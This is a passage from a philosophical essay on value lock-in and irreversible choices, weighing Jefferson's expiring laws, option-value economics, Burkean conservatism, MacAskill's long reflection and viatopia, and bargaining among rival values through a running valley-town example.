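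It might help to ask only that institutions improve, without describing the best ones. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, suggest that, since we can't predict much about the distant future, we might do better to make institutions "better at getting better", for example through experiments and learning, than to aim at a blueprint. This seems sensible, but somebody still has to judge the experiments. Parents may agree that a new kind of school makes children richer and less devout, but disagree about whether it is an improvement.

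Goldstein and Salib's confidence in liberal institutions also rests partly on a contested standard, which measures welfare by how far people get what they prefer. By that standard, markets can promote welfare even when the people in them are selfish, so Goldstein and Salib doubt that value lock-in matters much to the case for these institutions. They acknowledge that lock-in might be more worrying if welfare consists of particular goods, such as pleasure, art or friendship.

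The rule would not need such a standard if a mistake were defined as whatever people later want to undo. This definition comes closest to neutrality, but it counts every reversal as a correction, whether people are abolishing slavery or bringing it back. It also isn't neutral towards people who think some things should be beyond revision. Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, argues that promoting "morally exploratory" values is not the same as accepting deep moral disagreement, because accepting such disagreement means tolerating closed-minded and morally cautious views too. Under the rule, people with such views can keep them but can't make them binding on later generations.

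Van den Bergh's supporters can object that slavery is not just another reversible policy, because slaves can't vote, organise or speak freely, and so have lost the means of correcting what their owners do to them. The rule would then forbid slavery, provided that slaves are among the people whose means of correction it protects. A slave-owning democracy could hold regular elections and let its citizens criticise anything and repeal any law, and those citizens might sincerely believe that they had kept every means of correction intact.

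## How should keeping what exists be weighed against room for correction?

Anything that makes an arrangement harder to change makes it harder to repair as well as harder to damage. Suppose the valley town required a four-fifths vote before anyone could alter the woods on the valley floor. A council short of money could no longer sell them to a timber company. But if disease spread through the oaks, a quarter of the voters could stop foresters from felling the infected trees. The town could exempt repairs from the rule, but then it would have to say which changes are repairs, and the timber company would probably claim that it was felling trees to thin the woods and keep them healthy.

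How strongly the woods should be protected depends on how good they are now and whether later voters are more likely to improve or spoil them. Thomas Jefferson thought a country could avoid judging its laws in this way if every law had an expiry date.

### Laws that expire

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter from September 1789, Jefferson argued that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, who may use it during their lives but may not burden it with debts that outlast them. The dead have no rights over it, so no generation can bind the next. Using a table of deaths, he calculated that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He concluded that every debt, law and constitution should lapse after 19 years, because the majority that made it no longer exists.

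Jefferson foresaw the objection that later generations can repeal any law they dislike. He replied that a power of repeal is no substitute for expiry, because factions, bribery and unequal representation often stop a majority from getting its way. An expiry date ends a law even when the legislature is too paralysed to repeal it.

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, written the following February, Madison pointed out that the same obstacles would stop a legislature from renewing good laws. Suppose a country has 100 laws, of which ten are bad. The legislature tries to remove every bad law and keep every good one, but obstruction defeats three in ten of the necessary votes. If laws last until repealed, three bad ones survive. If they expire unless renewed, all ten bad laws go, but so do 27 of the 90 good ones. Expiry is better only if keeping a bad law does more than nine times as much harm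 as losing a good one, or if the country has far more than ten bad laws. Deciding whether either condition holds requires judging the laws.

Madison also argued that the living inherit the earth with improvements made by the dead, and that accepting these improvements means honouring the conditions attached to them. If an earlier generation planted the valley's woods on the understanding that nobody would fell them, his argument gives the living some reason not to. Some debts, such as those taken on to repel an invasion, also benefit people who are not yet born. Madison required only that the burdens handed down not exceed the benefits. This test is reasonable, but applying it requires somebody to put a value on both the burdens and the benefits.

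His practical worries were that a government revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age, and that property would lose value as each deadline approached. He therefore preferred the usual view that people who don't object to a law tacitly agree to it. Without tacit agreement, he argued, even majority rule would need the express consent of everyone who came of age. This is a strong reply to Jefferson, but it works best where objecting is safe, because silence under a permanent tyranny would be very little evidence of agreement.

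In an 1824 letter to John Cartwright, Jefferson still held that a generation may bind itself only while its majority lives. He concluded that nothing is unchangeable except "the inherent and unalienable rights of man", an exception he chose on moral grounds. The people he enslaved throughout his adult life would have had no vote on renewing any law. His time limit also depends on voters dying, so if most of them were immortal, as digital minds might be, his argument would let them bind themselves for ever.

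### Mistakes that are cheap to fix

David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, was more concerned with the consequences of a wrong decision than with how long a decision lasts. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes the problem he started from. Early in the life of a technology, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it is slow and expensive. His example was the car, which people could have redesigned quite easily in 1908, when nobody could foresee air pollution from traffic.

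Collingridge thought that better forecasting would not solve this, and advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. Croy (1996) quotes his definition in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage while it lasts, and they can remove that damage quickly and at little expense. A town following this advice might put twenty small turbines in the river instead of building a dam. If the turbines killed the fish, anglers would notice within a season, and a crane could lift the turbines out.

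The advice is attractive as a neutral rule because it does not require a view about what a good valley looks like. But flexibility costs money. Genus and Stirling describe a trade-off with economies of scale, since one large dam will probably produce cheaper electricity than twenty turbines. Croy objects that a developer can't decide how much flexibility to buy without some forecast of how frequent and how serious the mistakes will be. In 1908 nobody foresaw exhaust fumes, so nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring them. Croy adds that every decision closes some options and opens others, so people really want more *desirable* options.

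Croy's first objection seems to prove less than he intends. We often know that a crane can remove a turbine but not a reservoir, even if we have no idea what will go wrong with either. But knowing which is easier to correct isn't enough for the town to decide how much extra it should pay for electricity. Genus and Stirling also note that Collingridge didn't explain how to determine who counts as affected by a technology, and so who gets to say that it was a mistake.

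### What waiting is worth

Economists have a method for working out how much flexibility is worth when a decision is irreversible, its results are uncertain, and people will learn more if they wait. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published it in 1974, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

Suppose the town's dam would yield benefits worth 5 million in the first period and 15 million in the second. If the town keeps the valley, there is a 40 per cent chance that it will prove to be worth 30 million in the second period, perhaps because a plant there turns out to cure a disease. Otherwise it will be worth nothing. The town will know which by the start of the second period, and can still build then. In millions, its choices are:

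| Choice | If the valley proves valuable (40%) | If it doesn't (60%) | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build now | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Never build | 30 | 0 | 12 |
| Wait, then build without having learned anything | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Wait, learn, then choose | 30 | 15 | 21 |

A council that compared only the first two rows would build at once. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages choose the irreversible course too often, even if they don't dislike risk. Averaging the valley's possible values ignores the town's ability to keep the valley if it proves valuable and flood it if it doesn't.

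Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, expresses option value as

E[max(keep, build)] − max(E[keep], E[build]),

where E means the expected value and both terms refer to the second period. The first term is what the town can expect if it learns before choosing, which is 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 15 = 21. The second is what it can expect if it must choose without learning, which is the larger of 12 and 15. Learning is therefore worth 6. The result can never be negative, because a council that has learned something can always make the choice it would have made anyway.

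Waiting is still not always best. The town gives up 5 in the first period to gain 6, so it comes out only 1 ahead. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, subtracts the best immediate commitment from the value of waiting, which gives 21 − 20 = 1. Both the 6 and the 1 are correct, but quoting the 6 as the benefit of postponing the dam would be an exaggeration.

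With so narrow a margin, small changes in the valuations reverse the decision:

| Assumption changed | Build now | Wait and learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20 | 21 |
| A valuable valley is worth 25, not 30 | 20 | 19 |
| A third of the 30 goes to villages downstream, and the town ignores it | 20 | 17 |
| Second-period benefits count for 20 per cent less | 17 | 16.8 |
| Waiting causes permanent flood losses of 3 | 20 | 18 |

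Waiting is the better choice only if the valley is worth at least 27.5 in the good case. If its value comes from a drug, chemists and accountants might estimate the figure. If it comes from people's love of wild rivers, economists must decide whose love counts and how to turn it into money. The boundary problem recurs in the third row of the calculation. In the fourth row, if the second period begins twenty years from now, a discount of 20 per cent reduces future benefits by only about 1.1 per cent a year. Some economists would apply such a rate because later generations will probably be richer, while others would ask why benefits should count for less just because they come later.

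The OECD chapter describes some evidence that such valuations matter more than the value of waiting. A study of forests in Costa Rica found that uncertainty justified keeping more of them, but this mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. But a survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa suggests that waiting can matter a great deal to the people concerned. Respondents implicitly wanted compensation for committing now instead of a year later, equal to more than 75 per cent of what they would pay on average for the improvement, though the survey had only 158 respondents.

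### What the town learns

Waiting has no extra value if nobody learns anything in the meantime, as *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* also notes. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone builds. That assumption is plausible if botanists are studying the valley's plants, but less plausible if the doubt is about whether people would enjoy living beside a lake, which the town might discover only by making one. In that case, a small trial dam would have some option value.

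The calculation also treats the later valuation as the correct one. If botanists discover a drug, the town has clearly learned something. But suppose they discover nothing, and a generation raised beside the wild river comes to love it. Their grandparents might have said that the valley was worthless and that sentiment had spoiled the young people's judgement. An economist who writes down 30 is siding with the young. That may be right, but the formula doesn't settle whether a change in values counts as learning, which is the question that arose over Daniel, Elsa and jazz.

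### Irreversible on both sides

The flood losses in the last row of the table make waiting irreversible too. The dam would have prevented a flood in the first period, and the town can't recover what the flood destroys. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, shows that acting and waiting are often both irreversible. Environmental damage may be permanent, which is a reason to adopt protective policies sooner than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis suggests. But the money spent on such policies may also be impossible to recover, as with Sunstein's power company and its pollution controls, which is a reason to adopt them later.

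The second effect can be large. In one of Pindyck's models, a permanent cut in pollution has an unrecoverable cost, and the harm from each unit of pollution varies unpredictably over time. Suppose the interest rate is 4 per cent and the harm varies by about 20 per cent a year with no trend. His formula then approves the cut only once the harm is twice the level that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would require, so the argument for keeping options open favours letting the pollution continue until then.

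Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analyses the two opposing effects for pollutants that build up over time, using climate change as his example. People who expect to learn more may want to emit less now, in case the damage is permanent, or to invest less in pollution control now, in case the investment is wasted. Pindyck summarises an earlier model of Kolstad's in which faster learning always favours lower emissions if all of the policy's cost can be recovered. If some of it can't, faster learning could favour either lower or higher emissions. The rule "avoid irreversible decisions" therefore can't settle how much to emit until somebody has compared the permanent damage, such as lost glaciers, with the wasted investment.

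Sometimes a third choice avoids the conflict, as Collingridge hoped. Suppose the town's turbines would yield 4 in the first period and 11 in the second, and that removing them after the first period would cost 1. If the valley proves valuable, the town removes them and gets 4 − 1 + 30 = 33. Otherwise it keeps them and gets 15. The expected value is 22.2, which beats both building the dam and waiting. This assumes that removing the turbines would restore the valley's full value, which is true if the value lies in a medicinal plant, but not for someone who treasured a river that nobody had ever touched.

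### Why start from what exists?

So far, keeping the valley has meant leaving things as they are, and building has meant changing them. Cass Sunstein criticised this habit of thought in *Lochner's Legacy* (1987). In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down a law limiting bakers to ten hours' work a day. Critics usually say that the judges imposed their own economic opinions on an elected legislature. Sunstein thought their deeper mistake was to treat the existing distribution of wealth and legal rights as natural, so that leaving it alone seemed neutral and changing it to help bakers seemed partisan.

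But the existing distribution also depended on law. Property law let an employer keep people out of his bakery, and contract law enforced the bargains that bakers made because they had little else to live on. In Sunstein's view, a state that upholds those laws is already intervening. When the Court upheld a minimum wage for women in 1937, it described low wages as a subsidy that the community paid to employers. Low wages are a subsidy only if the baseline is a living wage rather than the market wage. AI researchers had to choose a baseline for their impact measures too, but a baseline in law also determines who has to compensate whom.

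The choice of baseline can change the value assigned to the valley. Economists have repeatedly found that people demand more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. Suppose that, if the valley proves to be treasured, residents would pay 25 million to keep it but would demand 30 million to give it up. If the power company has a right to flood the valley, residents have to pay the company not to, so the valley is worth 25 million and the town should build now. If residents instead have a right to keep the valley, it is worth 30 million and the town should wait, even though the valley and the residents' feelings about it are the same.

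Conservatives have a good reply, which is that existing institutions are not an arbitrary starting point. Edmund Burke argued in 1790, against the French revolutionaries, that long-lived institutions contain more wisdom than any one person has. Friedrich Hayek later argued that traditions can carry knowledge that nobody can put into words. On this view, a reformer who can't see what an old rule is for has a reason to leave it alone, because generations have kept it when they could have dropped it.

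How strongly an institution's survival suggests that it is good depends on who could have ended it. Suppose half of all new institutions are good, and that each year people abolish 5 per cent of the bad ones and 1 per cent of the good ones. Of those that survive fifty years, about 89 per cent will be good. If bad institutions are so well protected that people abolish only 1 per cent of them a year too, half the survivors will be bad, and age will be no evidence of quality. Slavery lasted for thousands of years, largely because the people it harmed had no power to end it. Age is therefore better evidence for the town's market day, which traders could stop attending, than for anything the town's founders made impossible to amend.

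In *Due Process Traditionalism* (2008), Sunstein raised related doubts about Burke's argument. The many people who kept a tradition may all have had the same bias, or each generation may simply have copied the one before, so a hundred generations of acceptance may be little better evidence than one person's opinion. These doubts weaken the evidence from a tradition's survival but don't remove it. Someone who knows only that free people have kept an institution for centuries should probably be slow to abolish it.

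The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen made a conservative argument that doesn't treat age as evidence. He held that we have reason to keep valuable things that exist, even when we could replace them with something somewhat better. A person may likewise cherish an old friend without claiming that no better friend is possible. This argument might justify keeping the valley's woods when a landscape architect offers finer ones. But Cohen meant it to apply only to things that have value, so someone has to decide which things do.

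### When nobody decides

The valley will change even if the town does nothing. Young people may leave for the city, the last farmers may retire, and scrub may cover their fields within a few decades, without anyone having voted to end farming. Values can change in the same way. Suppose 1 per cent of a population holds values that lead them to have more children, and this group grows 1 per cent a year faster than everyone else. If children keep their parents' values, the group will be a majority after about 460 years and 99.5 per cent of the population after a thousand, without conquering anyone or changing anyone's mind.

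In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom worries that drift of this kind might eliminate "all forms of being that we care about" while still producing complex and intelligent ones. In one of his scenarios, minds that run on computers hand over more and more of their mental work to more efficient specialised software, until nobody conscious is left. In another, competition favours those who work all the time and gradually removes play, art and other pleasures that no longer help anyone to survive. Even if each step were voluntary, the result could be as permanent as one imposed by a tyrant.

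He argues that, in some circumstances, only worldwide cooperation to steer evolution by changing which traits succeed could prevent this. A world authority might, for instance, tax the minds that only worked and use the money to support the rest. The phrase "that we care about" makes the value judgement plain. Someone who thought that whatever wins a fair competition deserves to inherit the future would see no disaster to prevent. It is also unclear what a rule against lock-in would require here, because leaving evolution alone allows much change at first but perhaps very little once the winners have taken over.

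In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson separates two ways that values might stop changing. An immortal power with fixed values might take over the world, or free competition might gradually select the fittest values. Hanson doubts the first will happen by default, because immortality isn't enough to keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change a great deal. He sees more danger in MacAskill's proposals for dealing with the second, which include a long period of reflection before humanity does anything irreversible, and international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. Enforcing these would take a central power strong enough to hold back change and limit competition, and such a power might fix its own values for good.

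Hanson guesses that values would converge much faster under a world authority than under competition. He also suspects that many people favour regulation because they believe they already know the best values and fear that these would lose. He complains that MacAskill doesn't consider the danger, which seems a little unfair, since MacAskill concedes in his lock-in paradox that preventing one lock-in may require another. But neither estimates how likely each route is, so it is hard to say whether a world authority would make lock-in more or less likely.

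The authority's charter could expire after nineteen years, as Jefferson would presumably have wanted. Voters would have to decide at each renewal whether the changes the authority had prevented were worth preventing. But an authority able to hold back every rival for nineteen years might also be able to secure its own renewal.

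## Could people with different values all accept such a policy?

People who disagree about what a world authority should prevent might still all accept a rule against lock-in if the reason for it appealed to each of them. The rule's justification would then be neutral, even though whoever wrote it had used value judgements to specify the details. The reason usually proposed is moral uncertainty. Anyone who isn't sure what matters most may gain by leaving the decision to people who know more.

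### Unsure what to want

Nick Bostrom argued in 2013 that if we are profoundly uncertain about our ultimate aims, there is great value in keeping, and ideally improving, our ability to recognise what is valuable and to steer the future towards it.

Suppose a member of the valley town's council thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the town should keep the valley and a 40 per cent chance that it should flood it. If she settles the matter permanently today, she has a 60 per cent chance of being right. A later council will do better only if it knows which choice is right, is willing to act on it, and still has the power to do so.

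Suppose each condition has an 80 per cent chance of holding, provided the ones before it hold, and the town chooses wrongly if any of them fails. Waiting then gives only a 51 per cent chance of the right choice, which is worse than deciding now. If each condition is 90 per cent likely, waiting gives 73 per cent. Waiting and deciding now are equally good when each condition is about 84 per cent likely. These assumptions are a little harsh, since a foolish council may be right by luck, but they show how much the argument depends on later people.

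In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse warn against relying on the idea that later people will know better, though it seems plausible to anyone who thinks morality has improved since the days of slavery. Modern people got their values from the history they are judging, so it is unsurprising that they approve of where it led. The record is also mixed by some modern standards. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 factory farms were slaughtering over 70 billion land animals.

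They also doubt that people would act on what they learned. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is mistaken, and people might use very intelligent AI advisers in the same way. Similarly, most people would probably still buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspected that, after countless years of reflection, they would think their partner's interests no more important than a stranger's.

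The later council might not have the power to decide, because somebody might already have made the decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years, leaving no time by default for long deliberation. This is a reason for a rule against lock-in, since the rule is meant to keep that power in later people's hands. It is harder for a rule to make those people wise and open-minded. If a town wanted wiser successors, its residents would also disagree about how to educate them.

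### People who are already certain

The argument weakens as people become more confident. In the same example, a councillor who was 95 per cent sure would need each condition to be more than 98 per cent likely. A councillor who was certain could gain nothing by waiting.

*AGI and Lock-in* includes reverence for a particular religion among the aims that AI systems could preserve for a very long time. A believer who was certain that people's souls depended on her faith might welcome an institution with that aim. She would see the freedom to abandon the faith as a danger rather than an option worth keeping.

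One can reply that she probably doesn't get to choose which values become permanent. If ten equally strong groups each tried to lock in their values and one was bound to succeed, she would have a nine in ten chance of living under another group's values. In a passage that Schliesser quotes, MacAskill adds that if everyone knew value lock-in was ruled out, nobody would feel pressure to lock in their values first. This should persuade most small groups, but a group that expects to win has much less reason to accept the rule.

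Some believers also have a religious reason to accept the rule. John Locke argued in 1689 that rulers can't save souls by force, because only sincere belief saves and force can't produce it. A believer who agrees with Locke would still have this reason if her church became the strongest.

Schliesser's own objection is about conscience. He draws on the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who holds that people's basic interest is in not having to take part in ends they find repugnant, rather than in choosing their own ends. A rule might leave a religious community free to live as it liked and still tax its members to pay for research into human enhancement. Schliesser also complains that MacAskill's movement presumes to act as humanity's partial legislator without the consent of the living or the unborn. That is a fair complaint, but the dam, the covenant and the yearly vote would also all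 affect people who never agreed to them.

### When the future is bad

Writers who give priority to preventing suffering have a different reason to refuse. Some hold that no amount of happiness can make up for sufficiently intense suffering, so they would reject a future in which almost everyone flourished while a few minds lived in torment. They could accept a permanent safeguard against the worst outcomes, but a strict rule against lock-in would forbid such a safeguard.

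They also doubt that open options help where people need them most. Some people argue that humanity should survive for now because it can always decide to stop later. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a post on the EA Forum, replies that the inhabitants of a terrible future would probably lack the ability or the motivation to end it. Suppose one possible future in ten is terrible, and people could end only one in a hundred of those. The option of stopping would then cut the chance of a lasting terrible future from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent. People in good futures might find it easier to stop, but they would have no reason to. The post recommends putting some effort into preventing the worst outcomes, and does not recommend making extinction more likely.

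People can have a similar worry without being especially concerned about suffering. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew accepts, for the sake of argument, the theory of value held by longtermists, who give priority to improving the far future. He replaces their usual rule of maximising expected value with one that gives more weight to the worst cases, and the new rule sometimes recommends hastening human extinction. Most people would reject that advice, but a cautious person could reasonably share the underlying fear of leaving everything open.

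A supporter of the rule can answer that a permanent safeguard written now may protect the wrong beings. Nobody knows whether digital minds could suffer, so a list of forbidden cruelties might leave out most of the victims. The safeguard could allow later generations to add to the list but never shorten it. That seems workable for torture, which almost everyone condemns, but harder for wildlife. Someone who loves nature might want to spread forests and animals to other planets, while someone focused on suffering might think mainly of the animals that would starve or be eaten alive. If either could add an entry that nobody could remove, it would bind the other permanently.

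### People who are alive now

About 60 million people die every year. If AI could soon cure most diseases, a rule that delayed those cures for a century could lead to billions of avoidable deaths. Someone who cares mainly about people already alive would gain very little from wisdom that arrived three hundred years later.

Most cures, such as one for malaria, would not have to wait, because they close off few futures that anyone wants. Stopping ageing is a harder case because it would save more lives than any other cure but might also keep the same rulers and voters in place indefinitely. A strict rule against lock-in might therefore have to forbid it, and an eighty-year-old could reasonably reject such a rule.

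MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a possible trade between groups that want resources soon, for instance to help people alive today, and groups that don't mind when they get them. The impatient groups could take more now and leave the patient ones a larger share later. This could satisfy both if the impatient groups want food and medicine, but not if they want something that would itself lock in the future.

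### The long reflection

Toby Ord and MacAskill have promoted a "long reflection", a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what is valuable before doing anything momentous and irreversible, such as settling other star systems. It is the second of Ord's three stages, after humanity has greatly reduced the risk of destroying itself and before it fulfils its potential. Ord suggested it might take centuries or more. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, quoted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), suggests perhaps tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill once mentioned a million years.

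The proposal ought to suit people with many different views, because it postpones the choice between them. But Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that humanity could make itself safe without first making some of the decisions it was supposed to reflect on. Ending the risk of nuclear war might require a world government, or one dominant state with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. People would have to choose one of these before the reflection began, and might be unable to undo it afterwards.

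Hanson's worry about a central power strong enough to hold back change applies here too. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, argues that irreversible change usually comes from many small choices that push in the same direction and, within a few decades, add up to something extremely hard to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war, and he would call it "world government". People would grow used to a static world and come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block it, and the reflection might last forever.

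Supporters could reduce the power required by forbidding only a short list of acts and leaving ordinary social change alone. That might work for settling other star systems, since launches would be fairly easy to detect. It would work less well for parents choosing their children's genes. No single choice would matter much, but billions of them could change human nature, and stopping them would mean policing family life everywhere. A shorter list would weaken Hanson's objection but allow more lasting changes during the reflection.

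MacAskill now thinks the reflection might not need to last long, because superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in every field) could do an enormous amount of thinking in a short time. That would shorten both the wait for people now living and the rule of whoever enforced it. But people would have less time to understand the conclusions. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the task to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. An argument that would persuade someone after a million years of thought may not persuade them this year, and if they acted on it anyway, they would be trusting the AI.

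### A good place to stop on the way

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes a broader aim, of which the long reflection is one version. A viatopia is a society well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody in it yet knows what such a future would be like. He compares humanity to lost adventurers who may not know where they should end up but know they should climb to higher ground and look around.

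MacAskill starts from John Rawls's idea of primary goods, things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. A society might likewise find wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a low risk of catastrophe useful, whatever future its members prefer. He adds conditions that would help it choose its direction, including a wide range of possible futures, decision-making in which better arguments win over time, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. He calls the list provisional.

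The list is attractive but less neutral than it first seems. Someone who believes technology corrupts people would not want more technological capability. And stability means some people will be unable to overturn the arrangements even if they want to.

MacAskill also posted the essay on the EA Forum as *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, where a footnote defines viatopia more exactly. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Suppose such an outcome is worth 100, and a society has a 60 per cent chance of a future worth 90 and a 40 per cent chance of one worth nothing. Its expected value is 54, so it qualifies. Someone who gives priority to preventing suffering might rate the second future at −200 because it contains some minds in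 torment, which would lower the society's expected value to −26 and disqualify it.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* makes a related criticism of a model by MacAskill and Moorhouse. In the model, a future's value is the product of factors that each lie between zero and one, so no future can have negative value.

In a January 2026 reply to the viatopia essay, David Mathers asked why people who have been so bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. MacAskill's comparison with the lost adventurers partly answers this, since high ground can be easier to find than home. But the adventurers all want to get home, so they know what high ground is for. People who disagree about the destination may also disagree about which intermediate states lie on the way.

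Wei Dai raised this problem about arguments. People disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so they can't just agree to let the better ones win. He thought a solution might require a breakthrough in understanding how to reason about philosophical questions, one so convincing that everyone accepted it. A society could instead specify fair procedures for debate without agreeing on which arguments are better, but those procedures wouldn't guarantee that the better arguments win.

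Another commenter, Simon, suggested relying on markets, with governments preventing monopolies and taxing harmful side effects. Ord pointed out that economic theory shows that, under ideal conditions, markets reach a state in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. That isn't the same as maximising social welfare, because in principle it could mean a wonderful life for one person and misery for eight billion. Simon agreed that redistribution mattered, but this doesn't settle the old dispute about how much to redistribute.

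Mathers also noticed that the essay didn't mention the concentration of wealth or power. MacAskill discussed the problem in an interview recorded the following month, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, where he argued that it would be safer for a coalition of democracies to build superintelligence than for any single actor to do so. Many people who value democracy would find that reassuring, but people outside the coalition would have to trust its members with the future.

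### Reflection or bargaining

MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss two ways people with different values might all reach a future they consider very good. They might reflect until they agree, or keep their differences and bargain.

They don't expect reflection to bring enough agreement. Almost everyone now values health and wealth, but partly because these help with nearly any aim. As technology improves, people will be able to pursue their aims further, and aims that once required the same things will require different ones. For example, a life designed for maximum pleasure might become a featureless bliss with hardly any preferences left, which someone who values the satisfaction of preferences would consider a poor life.

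Even two people who wanted as much happiness as possible would have to agree on which experiences are happiest and which kinds of brain or machine produce them most efficiently. If there are no objective moral truths, MacAskill and Moorhouse see little reason to expect people with different starting points to reach the same answers. If there are such truths, people might find them too strange to act on.

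This weakens one hope behind a rule against lock-in, that people who keep their options open will eventually agree on what to do with them. It doesn't make the rule pointless, because people who never agree may still want time to bargain.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about bargaining. Suppose most people want a pleasant version of ordinary human life, and a minority wants as much happiness as the universe can hold. The majority could have our galaxy and the minority could have all the others that humanity can reach, so each side would get nearly everything it wanted.

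Such bargains work because the two sides want different things, so they work badly when both want the same resources for incompatible purposes. If Annie and Bob each want every resource devoted to worshipping a different god, neither has much to offer the other. Either of them might do better by dealing with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment.

Bargaining also makes threats possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob pays her. Bob loses whether he pays or not, and the more he cares about preventing suffering, the more she can demand. People who care most about preventing suffering therefore have a reason to reject a bargaining system that can't reliably prevent such threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't studied threats closely and aren't sure all parties would accept a legal system that could prevent threats.

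The rules of the bargain matter too. Under majority rule, the majority could ban something it cares little about but a minority values highly.

### What agreement would show

Rawls distinguished two kinds of agreement. In a *modus vivendi*, rival groups keep the peace because none is strong enough to win. He gave the example of Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, when each side held that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. Toleration between them would have been only a truce, which either side might have abandoned if it became dominant. In an overlapping consensus, each group supports the shared rules for its own moral reasons, and would keep supporting them if it became stronger.

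People could accept a rule against lock-in either as a truce or as part of an overlapping consensus. It is a truce for a believer who accepts it because her church would probably lose a race for power. If she instead agrees with Locke, she could be part of an overlapping consensus with a utilitarian who is unsure what happiness is and a democrat who thinks each generation should govern itself. The difference matters a great deal for a rule meant to last, because over thousands of years some group will probably become strong enough to break a truce.

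An overlapping consensus would show that people can support the rule without agreeing on what a good life is. The rule's justification would then be neutral in a substantial sense. But Rawls sought agreement only among reasonable views, whose holders are willing to live with others on fair terms. This excludes a believer who would impose her faith on everyone if she could. Excluding her can be defended, but only by relying on a moral view about how people should treat one another. Rawls also thought that even fair institutions could not be neutral in effect, since some ways of life will gain followers under them and others will die out.

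Suppose all 1,000 adults in the valley town sign a rule against any permanent decision about the valley for the next thirty years. The conservationists sign because the valley will stay dry. The dam's supporters sign because the rule blocks the covenant and lets them try again later. A seventy-year-old farmer signs because he is tired of the quarrel, though he had hoped for cheap electricity from the dam. The conservationists get what they want for thirty years, while the dam's supporters get only a chance of winning later and the farmer probably never gets cheap electricity.

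The terms people will accept also depend on what they expect if they refuse. Suppose the power company and the residents can share a gain of 100 million if they reach a deal. If neither side would get anything without one, a standard formula by the mathematician John Nash gives each side 50 million. If the company could make 40 million without a deal and the residents nothing, the formula gives the company 70 million and the residents 30 million. Both sides have a reason to sign in either case.
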